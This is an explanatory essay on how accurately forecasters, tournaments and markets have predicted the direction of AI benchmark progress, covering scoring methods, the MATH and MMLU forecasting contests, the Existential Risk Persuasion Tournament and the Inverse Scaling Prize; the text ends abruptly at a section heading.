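# How well forecasters and researchers predict the direction of AI capability trends

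## What it means to predict the direction of a trend

AI capability forecasting means stating what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, usually with probabilities. Since 2016, and much more often since 2021, AI researchers, forecasters and traders on prediction markets have made numerical forecasts of this kind, and many of the dates have now passed. Most of the forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions with one right answer each. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Because the scores are public and dated, anyone can check an old forecast against them.

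Predicting the direction of a trend means predicting whether progress will continue as before, speed up, flatten out or reverse, which people who rely on forecasts often need to know. Forecasts are usually judged by how far they were from the actual result. If a forecaster expected 50% and the best system scored 62%, the forecast was 12 points off. But a forecaster can miss the score badly and still be right about the direction, or come close to the score by luck while wrongly expecting progress to stall.

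### Level, speed, change of speed and sign

Suppose the best systems score 20% on a benchmark in one year, 30% in the next and 40% in the third. A forecast for the fourth year can be right or wrong about four things. The level is the score itself. The speed is the gain per year, which has been 10 points. The change of speed is whether that gain grows or shrinks. A score of 55% would mean that progress had sped up, and 43% that it had slowed. The sign is whether the score goes up or down, and it would change only if the score fell below 40%.

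It has mostly been easy to predict whether AI benchmark scores will rise or fall, since scores on most benchmarks rise. It is harder to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down, and harder to check the prediction afterwards, because the check requires at least three measurements and their errors accumulate. If each score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the gain between two scores has an error of about 3 points, and the difference between two successive gains has an error of about 5. A difference of 4 points between successive gains could therefore easily be due to random error.

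### Plateaus, reversals and the record score

A plateau is a period in which a measure stops rising or rises much more slowly than before. Saturation is a plateau that occurs because scores are near the highest value the test allows. A reversal is a change from rising to falling or from falling to rising. U-shaped scaling is a pattern across model sizes in which performance falls and then rises as models grow. For each pattern, the table shows scores for five invented models, ordered by date or size, alongside the record score, which is the best score any system has reached so far.

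| Pattern | Score of each model (%) | Record score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 40, 55, 62, 63, 63 | 40, 55, 62, 63, 63 |
| Saturation | 70, 88, 95, 96, 96 | 70, 88, 95, 96, 96 |
| Reversal | 40, 55, 62, 54, 45 | 40, 55, 62, 62, 62 |
| U-shape | 60, 48, 35, 50, 72 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 72 |

The reversal does not appear in the right-hand column. A record cannot fall, so a drop from 62% to 45% produces the same flat line as a plateau. The U-shape becomes a long plateau followed by a jump, which a reader would take for an acceleration.

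Most tournament questions are about records, such as the best score on a benchmark by 30 June, because records are easy to look up and hard to dispute. These questions can test whether forecasters anticipate plateaus and accelerations, but not reversals, since a record can't fall. Trend lines through record-setting models have the same limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the speed of progress from models that were the best available at release, which is a sensible way to measure the frontier but can't show a decline. Detecting a decline requires a measure that can fall, such as performance on one task across all the sizes of a model family. Researchers use this approach to look for inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models get larger.

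Saturation also needs a careful definition, because a benchmark's ceiling is not always 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep top scores below 100%, and that scores on a test with four options per question start at about 25%, the result of guessing. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but have plateaued below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. They found nearly half of 60 language benchmarks saturated.

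That count may include some stagnant benchmarks. The index behind it mainly measures how close the top five models' scores are, and it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Under Akhtar and colleagues' formula, a 10,000-question test whose top five scores range from 88% to 90% gets about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same test with scores from 29% to 30% gets 0.98, although most of the questions remain unsolved. A forecaster should treat the two cases differently, because scores near 90% have little room to rise, while scores near 30% can start rising again as soon as developers find a better training method.

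### Why the scale matters

A gain of two points means different things at different places on a benchmark. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of tasks solved, and going from 10% to 12% adds a fifth. One common remedy is the log-odds scale, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with

ln(p / (1 − p)).

The log-odds scale turns a score of 50% into 0 and stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. The step from 2% to 4% is −3.18 − (−3.89) = 0.71, and the step from 10% to 20% is only slightly larger, at 0.81. The step from 10% to 12% is 0.20. So on this scale, a forecaster who expected 2% and saw 4% made nearly as big a mistake as one who expected 10% and saw 20%.

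Whether a trend is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale used to measure it. A score that rises from 50% to 70% to 85% gains 20 percentage points and then 15, so it is slowing down on that scale. In log-odds, the same score gains 0.85 and then 0.89, so it is speeding up slightly.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that no choice of scale really solves this. If one model outscores another, that is evidence that it is better at whatever the benchmark stands for, so scores can show whether ability is rising or falling. But a small step in score might be a large step in ability, or the reverse, so scores alone can't support claims about speed or acceleration. The argument applies most strongly to claims about AI capability in general. A forecast about a specific measure can still be right or wrong, provided the forecaster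 fixed the unit beforehand.

Two measures cover longer periods than any single benchmark can. One is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Researchers estimate it by timing professionals on a set of tasks, fitting a curve to the system's success rate against those times, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses the stated rate.

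Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software. People often misread it as the time an AI agent spends working, but agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

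The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one capability number for each model. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

For the index, Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a, will score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so the log-odds of the score equal a(C − D). If capability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, while the percentage score follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The steeper the slope, the faster the score rises in the middle. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The same steady rise in capability would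 therefore look like a sudden leap on ARC-AGI and a gradual improvement on WeirdML.

Whether time horizons are accelerating also depends on the units. A horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 is accelerating in hours but growing steadily in doublings. Lewis gives the example of two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. In minutes, the gain between them is larger than all previous AI progress, which is hard to believe, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings.

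Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

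For this measure, the speed of the trend is more reliable than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changes in speed are less certain. METR's task set combines a suite of very short tasks with suites of longer ones, and Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration of 2024 may be partly an effect of models moving from the short tasks to the longer ones. METR's own staff, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

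### Surveys, tournaments and markets

Forecasts about AI come from three main sources, and each gives people a different reason to answer well. In an expert survey, researchers ask people who work on AI for a probability or a date. Respondents know the systems first-hand, but they typically gain nothing by being right, and many of the dates are decades away. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, add that a question's wording can change the answers a great deal and that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it.

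A forecasting tournament has questions with deadlines, rules for settling them, and a score for every answer. It rewards accuracy, at least when a better score earns a bigger prize. When only the winner gets a prize, forecasters can improve their chance of winning by making bolder forecasts than they believe. Organisers often recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments, alongside domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, works much like a continuous tournament.

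In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. If the true probability is 70%, a trader who buys at that price makes 10 cents per contract on average. Traders therefore profit by being the first to act on information that the price does not yet reflect, and Sarma and colleagues credit markets with reacting to news faster than annual surveys do. They are less impressed by markets on distant events, because traders' money stays locked up until the question settles and, where few people trade, a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price.

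### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) notes that an uninformed forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and that the rule is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would raise their expected score to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

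Many AI questions ask for a number, such as next year's best score, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score is the counterpart of the Brier score for these forecasts. To compute it, one treats "will the result fall below this threshold?" as a yes-or-no question for every possible threshold, squares the error on each, and adds up the results. If the result is 62%, a forecaster who predicted 50% with complete certainty scores 12, the distance between the two numbers. A forecaster who gave a bell curve centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points gets a better score, about 7.5, because the curve put some probability near 62%.

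Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80%, about 80% should occur. Good forecasts need calibration, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. If half of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which questions will. Calibration is also hard to judge in AI, because one unexpectedly strong model can push ten benchmarks past their forecasts in a single year, and since those ten misses share a cause, they are closer to one mistake than to ten separate ones.

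A forecaster's score means little without a baseline forecast to compare it with. A baseline is a mechanical rule that a human should beat, and two common ones are to predict no change and to predict that the trend will continue. Suppose a benchmark score rose from 40% to 50% last year and reaches 58% this year. Predicting no change gives 50%, which misses by 8 points, and predicting that the trend will continue gives 60%, which misses by 2. A forecaster who said 54% misses by 4, which is better than the first rule but worse than the second.

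The trend rule's prediction depends on the scale. If scores rise from 80% to 90%, a straight line in percentage points gives 100% next, while a straight line in log-odds gives about 95%. On any scale, the rule can only continue the existing direction. Sarma and colleagues list this as a basic limit of extrapolation, which cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Human forecasters therefore have the most to add when a trend changes.

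In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher now at METR, describes a forecast of the longest measured time horizon at the end of 2026. In January it was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought that growth might have sped up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a newer model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra already judged the forecast much too low. Cotra had correctly predicted that the time horizon would rise and had leaned towards a faster pace, though apparently not far enough. The level was much harder to determine, because the test had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

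## Two tournaments on the same tests, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants had until the end of September to give probability distributions for the record score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

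Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH contains free-response problems from American high-school mathematics contests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two test computer vision. Something Something v2 requires a system to recognise actions in short videos. The fourth benchmark measures robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An attacker slightly alters the pixels of each photograph to fool the system, and the score is the share of photographs the system still labels correctly.

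Prizes averaged only about $20 per forecast, because 60 to 70 people shared each benchmark's $5,000 pool, which covered all four years. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the contest, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023).

The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022. The last column of the table gives each miss on the log-odds scale.

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Record (%) | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
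|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. That count alone is fairly weak evidence of bad calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster answering four unrelated questions would still see two or more results outside the intervals about 5% of the time, and MATH and MMLU are related, since better language models raise scores on both. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence, because the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20%.

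### The miss on MATH

When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems, or −2.60 in log-odds. The forecasters predicted 12.7% (−1.93), a rise of 0.67. The actual result was 50.3% (0.01), a rise of 2.61, which is almost four times as large as they predicted. In percentage points, the rise was more than seven times as large as predicted. The ratio is smaller in log-odds because that scale gives more weight to changes in very low scores, such as the near doubling the forecasters predicted. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.61 and the forecasters missed by 1.94, so their error was about a quarter smaller.

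Minerva, a language model from Google, set the new record. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes what Google had changed. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages with their formulas left in, which earlier web-scraping tools had often removed. Minerva also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which works because there are usually more ways to get a problem wrong than right. This voting added almost 17 points, compared with 7 from making the model 8.7 times larger.

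The researchers who built MATH partly predicted this. They wrote in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. That was a sound reading of the trend at the time, but it gave no indication of how soon better algorithms would arrive, and they arrived within about 18 months. A forecaster who expected a low score because of this warning was also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that nobody would find better algorithms quickly.

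The problems may also have looked harder than they were. The computer science students who tried MATH for its creators scored between 40% and 90%, which could suggest that a machine scoring 7% was years away from doing well. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Matthew Barnett later looked through the problems and commented on Cotra's article that he thought many of them, perhaps most, needed only the routine use of a known method. He added that the students' low scores might reflect the time limit, which was one hour for 20 problems without a calculator.

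There was also a precedent for a jump. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of language models, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. First scores on a new benchmark are often low because nobody has worked on it yet, and few people had tried MATH by the summer of 2021. This would have justified a much wider distribution, though not a central forecast of 50%.

### Was it the forecasters' fault?

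Timing may explain why the forecast was too low. Google published Minerva on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. Until then, the best published result was 6.9%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published Minerva two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

The size of the 2022 miss, and even its sign, depended partly on luck. That luck doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for later years. In 2021 the forecasters expected scores of about 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early, and a delay of a few days or even months would make little difference to that. The timing does show that a record on a young benchmark can depend on one paper. A sensible forecast for June 2022 would have had two peaks, one near 7% in case nothing big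 came out and another much higher in case something did.

Hypermind's software made such a forecast difficult. It did not let participants combine two separate humps, and on some questions it capped the width of the distribution. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval. Lifland had not reached the cap on MATH, and thought the result would very probably have been above the 95th percentile even with a better interface.

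Low pay is another possible explanation, but there is some evidence against it. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH record for 2026 using software that accepted any distribution. The score Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they too would have been badly surprised. This is only one group and one question, but their forecast was much too low even with better pay and a better interface.

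Steinhardt's impression in 2022 was that AI researchers would have done worse than the crowd. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the crowd expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and was unsure whether a personal forecast range would have reached even 50%. The evidence about other researchers comes from conversations, because hardly any of them had written down a forecast.

### The shortfall on adversarial images

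The robustness test was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than the forecasters expected. They predicted 70.4%, and the record was 66.6%. That record dated from early 2021 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of test, so it did not change during the contest's first year.

The plateau was short, and the leaderboard record passed 70% in early 2023 and 73% in 2024. The score that forecasters expected in June 2022 came less than a year late, a much smaller error than on MATH, where the expected score came three years early. Still, forecasters in that round predicted moderate, steady progress on both tests and foresaw neither the pause nor the jump on MATH.

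Steinhardt found the contrast worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties such as robustness were improving slowly. Four benchmarks are too few to establish that, and the other vision benchmark rose only a little more than forecasters expected. A simpler reading is that progress in language models surprised the forecasters in 2022, but they were roughly right about vision.

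### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt challenged other researchers to publish forecasts for the following June, and was the first to do so. Steinhardt's research group made its forecasts in a one-hour meeting and published its reasoning, so readers can check the reasons as well as the numbers.

For MATH, the group started by extending the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85%. But on other benchmarks a large early gain had usually led to slower progress, so the group guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace, which gave a forecast of 71%.

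They then made a second estimate by listing improvements that were still available. Choosing among Minerva's answers by a better method than voting could easily add 8 points and might add 25. Further training on mathematics might add about 5, a better-trained underlying model about 4, and better chain-of-thought prompting 3 to 5. Allowing for the chance that only some of this would happen, they expected a gain of 21 points, which again gave 71%.

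Finally, they estimated the chance of a year without major advances. Record-setting language models had been appearing at about 1.7 a year. If such events arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For big papers on mathematics, they guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but a slow year for language models would probably also be a slow year for mathematics, and a new model might come out without anyone testing it properly on MATH, so they settled on 12%. The median forecast on Metaculus was 74%, so Steinhardt raised the final forecast slightly, to 73%.

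The best overall score on MMLU was 67.5%, by DeepMind's Chinchilla, but the group noticed that combining it with Minerva would do better. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics questions, against Chinchilla's 54.9%, and those made up 19 of the 57 subjects. Using the better model for each part would add 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points. In a sense, the technology of July 2022 was already at 74.2%, although no single model had scored that. Allowing for further progress, the group forecast a median of 82%.

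The table compares these forecasts with the crowd on Hypermind as it stood in July 2022, and with the two mechanical baselines.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Same points per month as before | 85.1 | 81.9 |
| Hypermind median | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Steinhardt median | 73 | 82 |
| Actual record | 69.6 | 86.4 |

Hypermind's MMLU forecast was lower than the 74.2% that two existing models could have reached together. Steinhardt pointed this out publicly a month before the contest closed to new forecasts, but the result was still far outside the crowd's distribution.

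On MATH, Steinhardt easily beat both baselines by predicting a slowdown. The record's growth fell from 2.9 points a month to 1.6, which is 55% of the earlier pace, and the group had guessed 60%. On MMLU, the group expected growth to slow to 75% of its earlier rate of 1.2 points a month, but the record rose by 1.6 points a month. Measured from the 74.2% that was already available, though, growth was 1.0 point a month, and the group was right that it would slow. I would not put much weight on either reading of MMLU, since they differ only in whether a gain counts when it becomes possible or when somebody publishes it.

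The MATH record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, further trained on mathematics. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) attributes about 5 points of the gain to GPT-4's size, 4 to a better balance between size and training data, 2 to more data overall, and 8 to training the model to write its solutions step by step. Having less mathematical training data than Minerva probably lowered GPT-4's score by a point. Most of these factors were on the 2022 list, with roughly correct estimates of their size. The list left out the growth in general training data, and nobody in the group had considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respect.

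The largest item on the list, a better method of choosing among answers, appeared in the same OpenAI paper and was worth about 10 points. It didn't count because OpenAI had trained it on data that the contest rules excluded. On MMLU, the group had expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the test, and GPT-4 set the record with no special training for it. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had published few details of how it built GPT-4, so the breakdown of the MATH gain is an informed guess by the person whose forecast it supports.

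### Ranking the groups

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of his own forecasts, followed by the AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in that tournament, and finally Hypermind. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. Two questions are too few to say much more about calibration.

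The middle of the ranking was provisional because the 2022 tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so there were no results to check in 2023. Steinhardt instead used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024, which had an extra year of information. A result should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%.

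This reversed Steinhardt's view from a year earlier, when researchers had seemed worse than professional forecasters. Part of the reason may be that researchers who agree to enter a tournament know more than the average researcher. Steinhardt also suspected that effort mattered, because the earlier impressions came from casual conversations, while the new forecasts were formal and involved some money.

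Inside knowledge could also keep people from forecasting. One participant in both contests said in a comment on Steinhardt's review that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score in confidence months before it became public. Other insiders may have done the same. If so, tournaments will tend to lose their best-informed forecasters shortly before a surprising result.

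GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code, according to a paper published within weeks of the June 2023 deadline. This started a dispute about the rules for later forecasts. Some commenters thought the score should count. Others replied that a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer, and that the students who provided the human comparison had no calculators. The two sides' figures for the current record differed by about 15 points, which was more than most of the forecasting errors that year.

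By the end of 2024 the record stood at 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question that Barnett wrote in 2021, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*. The Hypermind crowd of 2021 had expected 52% six months later than that. Whether progress on MATH slowed down after Minerva depends on the scale:

| Period | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 to June 2022 | 33 | 2.0 |
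| June 2022 to June 2023 | 19 | 0.8 |
| June 2023 to January 2025 | 17 | 1.4 |

Growth slowed in each period when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds it slowed after Minerva and then sped up again. The 2021 crowd predicted gains of about 8, 10 and 21 points for the years after June 2022. It therefore expected progress to accelerate in percentage points, but the largest jump came first.

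### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although the summary *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses those two numbers. Most questions were about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and some had near-term answers that would let the organisers check people's accuracy.

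*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and updated their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

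Minerva came out near the end of the first stage, which allows a rough comparison of forecasts before and after its release. The superforecasters' early forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% in mid-2022, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts a great deal in the final stage. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, possibly because the experts had already heard about Minerva.

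Some participants also knew about the Hypermind contest, and one cited Steinhardt's first-year results in the discussion as a warning against underestimating progress. The final forecasts were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probability each group gave to what eventually happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The last question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome that people were also betting on in prediction markets.

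| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

For the three scores, the percentages presumably give the chance of a result at least as high as the real one. If so, an unbiased forecaster would average around 50% over many questions, since results would be above the median about as often as below it. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results. If the four were effectively one question, the odds would be closer to one in ten and one in four. So the superforecasters probably underestimated AI progress, and the evidence that the experts did too is weaker.

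The gap between the superforecasters and the experts made little practical difference on the Olympiad. If it is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

On QuALITY, the direction of the forecasting error also differed between measures. The institute found that scores were higher than both groups had expected. Metaculus forecasters made the opposite mistake on Eli Lifland's question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), which used only the harder QuALITY questions and a scoring rule that takes off marks for wrong answers. The crowd forecast 80.6 for the start of 2025, and the result was 69.7. The harder questions may explain some of the difference. A record also rises only when somebody runs the test and reports the score,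 and Steinhardt had already noticed that nobody had formally documented several likely improvements on MMLU.

Discussion between the experts and the superforecasters did not always help. Both groups forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, and both ended up between about $100 million and $180 million. Cotra thought in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Readers of Cotra's article who looked up the details found that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and had come down after talking to them. One argument for a low number was that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and another was that companies were cutting budgets. The question is still open, but if Cotra was even roughly right, the experts' initial forecast was better than their final one.

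### Accuracy across all subjects

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects that included AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate across those 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

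This seems to conflict with the experts' clear lead on AI, but the questions about climate technology help to explain it. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

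In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may have shared a general tendency of specialists to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. The results so far don't show which explanation is right. Telling the two apart would require an AI benchmark on which progress was slower than expected, but progress was faster than expected on all four AI outcomes that the institute highlights.

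Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. If the true result is 62% and five people forecast 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%, they miss by 13 points on average, but their median misses by only 2 because the high and low forecasts cancel out. If they instead forecast 30%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 58%, all too low, the median misses by 17 points, about the same as the average person. Taking the median doesn't remove errors that forecasters share, and most of the error on the AI questions was shared.

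Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither the no-change baseline nor the trend baseline. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change baseline, though the evidence is weak, and did not beat the trend baseline. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Predicting no change works well for questions such as whether a country will use a nuclear weapon next year, but on MATH it would have given 50.3% for 2024, while the experts' median was 80%. Extending the trend would have worked better on MATH but overshot. At Minerva's pace, the record would have passed 100% before the end of 2023, and even in log-odds it would have been above 99% by the start of 2025, when it was actually 94.8%. To do well on MATH, a forecaster had to expect fast growth to continue and also judge how much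 it would slow down.

The institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their views of the long-term risks. The next set of questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, but only five AI experts answered.

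## Tasks on which larger models got worse, then better

In both tournaments, forecasters could assume that scores would rise, and the hard part was predicting how fast. On some tasks, though, scores fall as language models get larger, and a forecaster has to predict whether the fall will continue. From June to October 2022, researchers from New York University, the AI safety organisation FAR AI and elsewhere ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks.

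### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test questions with correct answers, show how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them, and explain why the failure mattered. The organisers then ran the questions on models that entrants could not test, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid contractors to answer a sample of each winning task. The contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time, so the inverse scaling was unlikely to come from wrong answers marked as right.

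The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds, 50 in the first and 49 in the second, and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned. They awarded no grand or second prizes, mainly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure it demonstrated would have serious consequences outside the test.

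One winning task was hindsight neglect. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. In one, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and wins. The bet's expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −$46.70, so taking it was the wrong decision. But the prompt opens with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model could get all ten right by looking only at the outcome, and that shortcut gives the wrong answer about David. Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored lower, apparently because they were capable enough to learn the shortcut.

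Another winner, NeQA, inserts the word "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. One asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Larger models increasingly chose "dog". A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of the original questions that a model answers correctly, and n the chance that it takes account of the "not". If the two are independent and each question has two options, the model's accuracy on the negated questions is

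an + (1 − a)(1 − n) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(n − ½).

A model answering at chance has an accuracy on the original questions (a) of 50% and also scores 50% on NeQA. If a rises to 90% but the model accounts for the "not" only 10% of the time (n = 10%), its NeQA score drops to 18%. With both a and n at 95%, it scores 90.5%. Increasing a lowers the score when n is below 50% and raises it when n is above 50%. A forecaster who looked only at the NeQA score would see a steady decline and might expect it to continue. Testing the same models on the original questions would give a, and the forecaster could then calculate n and see whether it was rising.

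### Four proposed causes

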